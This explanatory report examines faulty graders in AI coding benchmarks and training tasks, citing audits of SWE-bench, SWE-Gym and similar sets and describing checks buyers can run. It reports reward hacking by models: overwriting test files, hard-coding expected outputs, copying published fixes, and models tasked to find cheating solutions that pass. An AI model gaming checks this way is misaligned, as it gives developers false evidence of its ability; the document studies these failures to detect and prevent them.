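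In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

- 35.5 percent had tests that required a particular way of writing the fix, like the one that needed `get_annotation`.
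- 18.8 percent had tests for things the description never asked for. In one, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the description covered only the third.
- 5.1 percent had other faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose from those that models were failing. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems were faulty. Auditing failures also finds mainly false rejects, because when a grader passes wrong fixes, models appear to succeed and the problem is less likely to be audited.

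GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the unfair problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. The benchmark was partly testing memory on such problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

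Studies have also found that graders accept wrong answers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite research in which models passed 5.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to look for wrong fixes that would pass. Claude Sonnet 4 found such fixes for 22.4 percent of 49 SWE-bench Verified problems, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for an average of 57.8 percent over three runs.

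These figures aren't directly comparable. Rajan counted any passing fix that behaved differently from the original on some input, but only 21.8 percent of the tasks had a passing fix that differed on a case the problem described. The attacking models also saw some of the tests and part of the original fix, which a model in training normally wouldn't see. Still, the gap between 22.4 and 57.8 percent came only from using a stronger attacking model, so a vendor that tests a grader with an older model may miss flaws that a newer, stronger one will find.

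METR, which evaluates AI systems, had software maintainers judge models' fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) assumes that maintainers would also have rejected the fixes that failed the tests. METR called this assumption fairly reasonable, but OpenAI had published its evidence of widespread false rejects two weeks earlier.

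### Other benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for benchmarks in which models carry out tasks, and applied it to ten popular ones. In seven, a passing grade didn't reliably mean that the model had done the task. They also found seven with tasks that were impossible or that a model could pass without the skill being tested.

One benchmark simulated airline customer service. In 38 percent of its tasks, the right response was to refuse a request, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket, and the grader checked only that the booking records hadn't changed. A program that did nothing passed all of those, beating a system built on GPT-4o. In another benchmark, models could overwrite the test files and score 100 percent without doing any work. Other errors made scores too low. On a benchmark of computer use, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 web-browser tasks, which lowered one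 model's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026, had similar trouble. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Software had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers named tests that covered too little as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents.

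Some of the tests were wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one for an operator called "is not one of." The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true," but the test requires "false." The original programmers later corrected their mistake, but the benchmark still contained the uncorrected tests.

Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Two automated audits in the last stage flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on them, about two hours each.

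| Fault | Tasks changed or removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or its setup | 247 | Correct attempts fail |
| Tests require something unstated | 141 | Correct attempts fail |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Wrong attempts pass |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct attempts fail |
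| Other | 21 | Mixed |

The total overstates how many tasks were giving wrong scores. Many of the changes to grading software just stopped it from running thousands of irrelevant tests, and 15 of the "other" tasks only had their instructions reworded.

Rajan gave a model one attempt at each of 100 tasks in the repaired benchmark and found that wrong fixes passed the tests on 23 of them. The engineers had mostly been correcting cases where the tests rejected correct fixes, and they hadn't written new tests, so this result doesn't mean they did their job badly.

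The rival benchmark DeepSWE shows how much the method of checking matters. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by DeepSWE's maker, Datacurve, of 30 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark. A language model judged that SWE-bench Pro's graders, before the repairs, had accepted wrong work 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct work 24 percent of the time. DeepSWE's rates were 0.3 and 1.1 percent. Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, but Rajan also found few errors in ordinary use of DeepSWE, with 12 of 1,344 passing fixes judged wrong. But when Rajan's models looked for weaknesses, they found a wrong fix that passed for 9 of 112 tasks.

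### Tasks that developers train on

Unlike a bad benchmark, which gives developers a misleading score, a bad training task changes the model. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of coding tasks for training. Two language models examined every check in the tests that a fix had to pass. When either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, the models wrote different fixes that followed the instructions and ran the tests on them. Zhang and colleagues counted the check as unfair only if the tests rejected a reasonable fix.

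Of 2,001 tasks, 55 percent had a test that rejected correct work, though language models judged whether a fix was reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspicious checks without knowing the verdicts. For 33, both agreed that the required detail couldn't be worked out from the instructions or the code.

Faulty tests were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74 percent of those that a small model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, but those tasks did little harm in training because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

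The tasks that the model sometimes solved had more influence. One required a warning when programmers used an outdated feature. The instructions didn't specify the wording, but the tests accepted only the exact sentence that the original programmer had written. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of the wording, so training rewarded the model for guessing or remembering the sentence.

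Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, three times each. The copies trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. Removing only the tasks the model had never solved produced no such gain. The effect is modest and comes from one small model, but it is direct evidence that correcting graders can improve training.

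False accepts were common too. At least 26 percent of the distinct fixes that passed the audited tasks were wrong. When the researchers added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes and retrained, the benchmark scores did not detectably change. Those benchmarks may accept the same kinds of wrong fix, so they were a poor test of improvement.

Rajan also examined finished training data. The developers of one coding model had trained it on fixes that passed their tests. Of 873 such fixes that differed from the reference, 19.4 percent gave a different result in a case described in the task. A language model judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong, and nobody checked its judgments by hand. One of the wrong fixes matched the random numbers used in the tests and returned the expected answers from a hard-coded table.

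### When false accepts don't spread

If the argument so far is right, training will find a grader's false accepts and make them more common. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and found no sign of it. Zhang trained small models on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or roughly a hundred newer ones. The analysis plan was public before the results existed.

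The original tests passed some wrong programs, which raised the main model's training rewards by 8.4 points. But the share of such programs stayed roughly level from the first steps through step 400. On new tasks, the model trained with the better tests was only 0.2 points ahead, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. Results were similar for two other small models. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the extra tests rejected about 19 percent of passing fixes on the affected tasks throughout training, also with no clear rise.

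These results are compatible with those of Egashira and colleagues, who studied defects that a model could exploit on every problem. A model that learned to write "Certainly" earned a reward each time. In Zhang's study, each weak test accepted particular wrong programs for one task, and all 55 wrong programs in the largest category were different, so there was no general trick to learn. Egashira and colleagues also found that accepted phrases tended to disappear if they were rare at first and appeared with wrong answers.

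A false accept is most dangerous when the behavior that triggers it works on many tasks and the model already does it occasionally, as with overwriting the tests. Buyers should worry more about a defect in software that a vendor uses for all its graders than about an equally bad defect in one task.

There is less evidence on larger models and longer tasks. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which making half of the training graders too lenient lowered a model's true ability by 7 points. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that fixing graders before training misses weaknesses that appear only as the model improves, and proposes repairing the graders during training.

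### Proofs that a computer can check

Some graders don't make this kind of mistake. In formal mathematics, a model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Even a strange-looking proof passes only if it establishes the stated theorem. Reviewers don't need to sample attempts, because the kernel's rules cover every possible one.

Someone still has to state the theorem correctly. A translation from ordinary mathematics can leave out a condition, making the theorem impossible to prove, or add a contradictory one, making it trivial. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems. The audit produced 4,833 findings, including statements with each of these errors, and 398 of the findings had mechanical proof.

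Even so, this is a large improvement. The theorem is one fixed text, so a second mathematician can compare it with the original problem, much as a second worker can check a label, without having to consider how unseen attempts would be judged. But few commercial tasks can be stated this exactly. For example, nobody can write a theorem that defines a good marketing plan.

### Cheaper checks, less reliable repairs

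Code is also cheaper to check than human judgment because running it again costs almost nothing. Rajan's checks on the 49 SWE-bench Verified problems cost $14.36 in language-model calls, about 29 cents per problem. A buyer couldn't learn nearly as much about a human labeler for that price. In Zhang's study, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict fairly well which tests would reward wrong programs during training.

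These checks need a trustworthy reference, though. When Rajan's attacking model couldn't see any of the original fix, 31 percent of its supposed tricks were actually the correct fix. An audit without the original for comparison would have counted them as false accepts.

Repairs are even less reliable. Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block the tricks, but 61.9 percent of the new tests rejected the original fix, so using them would have replaced false accepts with false rejects.

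Repeatedly attacking and repairing graders works better on some tasks than others. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) has one model look for tricks while another patches the graders. On KernelBench, where models write fast numerical programs, this cut the success rate of publicly reported tricks from 62 percent to zero. On Terminal Bench, which covers a wider range of computer tasks, the rate for known tricks fell only from 50 to 39 percent. Tasks with a precise numerical result are probably easier to protect, but two benchmarks aren't enough to be sure.

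### Models that cheat less

Barber and Denain report that models became less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, although their interviewees still considered it a top concern. If models stopped looking for tricks altogether, deliberate attacks like Rajan's would matter less.

While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a recent leading model still copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those results held up once the researchers blocked its access.

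Good behavior by the model wouldn't prevent the other grading errors either. The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like honest mistakes, and the tests still rewarded them. An honest model can fix a diagram tool and lose points because it didn't name its function `get_annotation`.

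## Which labeling checks carry over to training tasks and graders

An engineer who fixed the diagram tool without seeing the original fix would probably fail the `get_annotation` test too. A buyer could therefore have found the fault in that test before training by paying one person for a few hours' work. Most labeling checks have a counterpart like this for tasks and graders, although each is weaker in some way when adapted.

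| Labeling check | Counterpart | What doesn't carry over | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Solutions with known results, run through the grader | A good score says little about solutions nobody tried | Measurements |
| Several workers per item | Blind solves, and a second grader | A majority vote | Measurements for second graders, little for blind solves |
| Process evidence | Full records of a model's attempts | Much of the guesswork about what happened off the screen | Measurements, mostly of models as readers |
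| Approval rates | The vendor's record of faulty tasks | Other customers' opinions | Interviews |

A small coding task illustrates what each check catches. A vendor supplies an online shop's program, which charges $5 for shipping on every order, and the instruction "Make shipping free for orders of $50 or more." The grader runs three tests. Shipping should be $5 on a $30 order, free on an $80 order, and free on a $55 order with a $10 coupon. The vendor also includes a reference solution, the task author's own correct version of the program.

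### What buyers ask for

The best public account of what developers want comes from Barber and Denain, who spoke to nine people in early 2026 and got written answers from nine more. Interviewees consistently put robustness to reward hacking first, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking. Several also wanted the model to pass a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. One founder was wary of tasks that no model passes, unless another person had solved them blind.

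People in the business saw quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. One founder said that finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them was. A researcher worried about how to make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". None of them gave a figure for how many tasks are faulty.

Barber and Denain compare the usual price of a task, $200 to $2,000, with an estimated $2,400 of computing to train on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) made that estimate in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed 64 attempts at the task, each using 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per use, and they expected developers to use each task five times.

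The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000, which would reduce the total from $2,400 to $480. The $15 was xAI's customer price for Grok 4, so it may overstate what a developer pays to run its own model. Erdil and colleagues work at Mechanize, which builds training tasks and benefits if developers decide that cheap ones are wasteful. Even at $480, a faulty $200 task would waste more in computing than it cost to buy. Five hours of an engineer's time at $50 an hour would cost $250, which is more than the task but only about a tenth of the $2,400 forecast.

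### A blind solve

The buyer first gives the shop's program and the instruction to an engineer who hasn't seen the tests or the reference solution. This engineer's code subtracts the coupon before comparing the order with $50, so it charges shipping on the $55 order and fails the third test. The instruction didn't specify whether to use the total before or after the coupon, so the buyer can now ask the vendor to add a sentence that does.

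A single blind solve can miss this fault because the engineer might read the instruction as the author did. If half of all engineers would read it that way, one blind solve misses the fault half the time, while three blind solves all miss it one time in eight.

Dan and colleagues used blind solves to check their repairs to SWE-bench Pro. For each instruction they revised, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote code from the new text, and that code had to pass the hidden tests. Their work shows that the method is practical for a large set of tasks, but it doesn't show how many faults the method catches.

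Blind solves also don't detect false accepts, because a competent engineer's solution doesn't test how the grader treats bad solutions. If contractors paste their work into chatbots, even a successful blind solve may be weak evidence that the task states everything a solver needs, since the solver's chatbot could make the same unstated assumption as the chatbot that helped write the task.

### Running the same solution again

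The buyer then runs the reference solution through the grader many times. A correct program can sometimes fail because of a slow network or files left over from an earlier attempt. If it fails 5 percent of the time, ten runs have a 40 percent chance of revealing the problem, and 59 runs have a 95 percent chance. This is one of the cheapest checks because it requires no human judgment.

Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, described faults of this kind in a June 2026 guest post for Latent Space. In one example, a simulated sales database returns old records when it is busy. The model acts sensibly on those records, loses reward, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Other environments don't reset fully between attempts, or return a default value without warning when a request times out. Some have buttons the real product lacks. The post also covers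 weak graders, such as one that rewards a customer-service model for marking a ticket "resolved" whether or not it solved the customer's problem.

Auriel W advises fixing the environment before anything else if it fails more than 5 percent of the time. This is one practitioner's rule of thumb, and the post includes no data to support it. An average can also hide a serious fault. If 4 percent of attempts use a refund button and the environment crashes every time, the failure rate is below the threshold, but the model will learn never to give refunds.

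A task that works when bought can also stop working later. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that models do by typing commands. The audit found 28 that needed repair, and 43 percent of those had problems because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed. Low-cost AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions. A buyer can do the same before each training run.

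Rerunning one solution tests only the parts of the environment that it uses. The sales database would also have looked fine unless the buyer had run many copies at once.

### Correct solutions that look different

The buyer next writes several correct versions of the shop's program, which are the closest equivalents of gold questions. Each differs from the reference, for instance by storing prices in cents or putting the shipping rule in a new function. If the grader fails one, it is testing how the author happened to write the reference code.

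*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes reviewing its graders for rigid checks that can penalize harmless formatting differences. The remedy is to loosen the check or, if that isn't safe, to tighten the instruction or drop the task.

Models can help find such faults by reading the tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two models to compare each task's instructions with its tests, and counted a task as too strict only if both flagged it. This method caught 89 percent of the tasks that human audits had identified as too strict, and wrongly flagged 4 percent of tasks known to be fine. As with text detectors, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate. Nine out of ten flags would be right if 30 percent of a vendor's tasks were too strict, but only slightly more than half if 5 percent were.

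Real tasks may include more borderline cases than the ones Aggarwal and Hu used for this evaluation. Still, when they relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61 percent of 2,186 previously failed solutions then passed, so the models were finding faults that affect scores.

### Solutions that are wrong on purpose

The grader should also reject bad work. At a minimum, it should fail the unchanged program, but that is a weak test. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks automatically and required the reference solution to pass and a do-nothing attempt to fail. A separate model then checked for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers, and found invalid tasks that had met both requirements.

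Mutation testing goes further by checking whether a program's tests would detect a bug. Programmers make one small change to a correct program and run the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If the tests still pass, the mutant has survived. *MIST-RL* (2026) lists typical changes, such as turning a plus into a minus, "less than" into "less than or equal to", or "and" into "or".

In the shop's program, a mutant might change "$50 or more" to "more than $50." It charges shipping on an order of exactly $50, which is wrong, but passes all three tests because none of them uses that amount. The remedy is to add a fourth test. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests reject:

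mutation score = rejected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Equivalent mutants are altered programs that still behave correctly. If a program counts in whole cents, "at least 5,000" and "more than 4,999" mean the same thing, so the grader should pass both versions. Someone has to identify these mutants, or the score will make the grader look weaker than it is.

The same idea works when a model produces something other than code. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in 780 ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Graders for 35 of the tasks accepted no clear errors larger than their stated precision, but four others did. The last grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the required locations were missing. Rajan's attacks hadn't found any of these five faults. Mutations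 can expose loose limits and unchecked parts of an answer that attacks miss, because attacks look for shortcuts a model might take.

Many graders check that a model did what it was asked without checking what else it did. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* tested two benchmarks by altering correct attempts. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, rejected all 168 attempts with missing or incorrect work. But in two groups of tasks it accepted all six attempts that repeated an action, such as sending someone the same payment request twice. WorkArena has models fill in business forms. When its grader ran only once, after submission, it accepted all 36 attempts that also filled in a field the task hadn't mentioned. The researcher wrote these alterations after reading the graders' code, so the results don't show how common such faults are. For AppWorld, counting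 the new records caught every duplicate without rejecting the correct attempts.

The shop's buyer should therefore test the grader with a program that makes shipping free but also removes the sales tax. Other useful bad solutions include one that hard-codes the tested orders and one that never finishes running. For math graders, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer.

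Getting a task and its grader right can take several rounds of checks. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which models write whole programs from scratch, a strong model first solved each task. The developers then broke its solution, emptied it out or added a forbidden shortcut. The first 11 tasks needed up to four rounds before the checks found no more faults.

Even a perfect mutation score covers only the mistakes that a person or program introduced. Models can look for others. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports that models told to cheat succeeded on 323 of 1,968 computer tasks (16 percent) without access to the grader's code.

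### A second grader

A buyer can also pay someone else to write a grader from the instruction alone. The new author might test an order of exactly $50, or expect the coupon to count. Running the same solutions through both graders and checking the ones they score differently would reveal either problem.

Two graders can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, and requiring a solution to pass both means that more good solutions fail. Suppose each grader passes 10 percent of bad solutions and fails 10 percent of good ones, independently of the other. Together they pass only 1 percent of the bad solutions but fail 19 percent of the good ones. It is better for a person to examine the disagreements.

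*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large test of this. For each solution that had passed a coding benchmark, a model read the instructions and wrote new tests for requirements the solution might have missed. The researchers kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and another model rejected tests that required more than the instructions did. Of 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks, 34.4 percent failed at least one new test. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the tests without first looking at each solution, rejected 19.8 percent of 11,041 passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified.

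These rates depend heavily on what counts as a requirement. On DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5 percent of passing solutions, while Rajan judged 0.9 percent wrong. Before counting a solution as wrong, Rajan required a different result on something the instructions stated, followed by three model verdicts. Rajan describes the count as a lower bound. The two audits also covered different solutions, but the gap is so large that neither figure is a safe estimate of how many passing solutions are wrong.

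The new tests weren't fully independent either. The reference solution had to pass them, so they couldn't reveal mistakes in it. To catch those mistakes, a buyer needs the second author to work out the answers separately.

Whoever writes the extra tests should run them instead of asking a model whether they work. In Rajan's experiments, a model judged whether new tests would reject known wrong solutions. Of its 61 "yes" answers that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong.

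### A trial with a model

A model now attempts a training task 64 or 128 times, which shows the buyer how hard the task is and often produces solutions that nobody on the project had thought of. Dan and colleagues had a model compare the tests in SWE-bench Pro with the instructions and a person review its flags, and found 161 suspicious tasks. They also ran four AI systems on every task and studied the failures, which flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the comparison had missed. In one, the instructions said to use a folder's name, and two systems reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

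The pass rate is a rough measure. If a model's true chance of passing a sound task is 2 percent, it will fail all 64 attempts 27 percent of the time, and a buyer who requires at least one success will then reject a good task. A current model, by contrast, would probably pass the shop task nearly every time and have little to learn from it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70 percent.

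A trial shows only how the current model behaves, and training will change that behavior. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its training environments were audited before the run but still needed 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during it, as the AI agents became more capable. Some of the fixes may have been minor, so the count doesn't show how much harm the faults did, but the initial audit wasn't enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and deliberate attacks before its release, and 28 tasks still needed repair.

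### Reading the attempts that passed

A model's attempt leaves a fuller record than screen captures of a contractor's work, because the environment can log each command and its result. Reading the record can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the finished work. For example, SWE-Gym, one of the public training sets used for *Avalon-M1*, left the original fix in the code's saved history. A model that copied the fix would submit a correct solution, and only the record would show the copying.

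Auriel estimates in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* that reading ten records takes about 90 minutes. At that speed, reading 128 attempts would take about 19 hours, so a buyer on a budget might read mainly those that passed. But Auriel also asks whether a person could have done the task with the information the model had, and that question applies most to failed attempts. Reading a few of those takes little time and may reveal an unfair test.

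Models are less reliable readers of these records. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether models could find reward hacking in 517 synthetic records of coding work. The best model's F1 score was 63 percent when it could compare several records and 45 percent when it saw one at a time. Newer models may do better, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) also found problems with stronger ones. Two models agreed on 93.6 percent of attempts, yet each matched the human verdict on only 19 of 25 cases. The researchers had deliberately chosen mostly difficult cases, so the models' usual accuracy is probably higher. Still, as with workers who consult the same chatbot, agreement between the two models was weak evidence that they were right, since they differed from the human on five of the 23 cases where they agreed.

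Human reviewers miss errors too. A tired reader could easily approve the program that charges shipping on an order of exactly $50, because it looks like a genuine solution. The mutation test is more likely to catch it.

### The vendor's record

After buying a few hundred tasks, a developer can count how many were faulty. This is the counterpart of an approval rate in labeling, and it can mislead in a similar way if the developer counts only how many tasks it accepted. A vendor could have a 99 percent acceptance rate simply because the developer never tested the graders with wrong solutions. The record should include faults found later, during training, and the developer should run the same checks on a random sample from every vendor.

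Developers have less reason than Mechanical Turk's requesters to be lenient about bad work, because they pay for the computing that a bad task wastes. Some already blacklist vendors over bad data, according to 硅星人. But a small sample is weak evidence for blacklisting a vendor. If three of 30 tasks are faulty, the vendor's true fault rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. The contractors who wrote the last batch may also have left before the next one.

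Requesters on Mechanical Turk could at least see a record that combined many customers' decisions. Barber and Denain describe the market for training environments as largely closed to outsiders and found no public measure of vendors' reliability. Their interviewees agreed that good quality control is hard to maintain as a vendor grows, but this doesn't show whether a vendor with few past faults will deliver a sound next batch. A developer could test that by using its own records to compare each vendor's fault rate in one quarter with its rate in the next.
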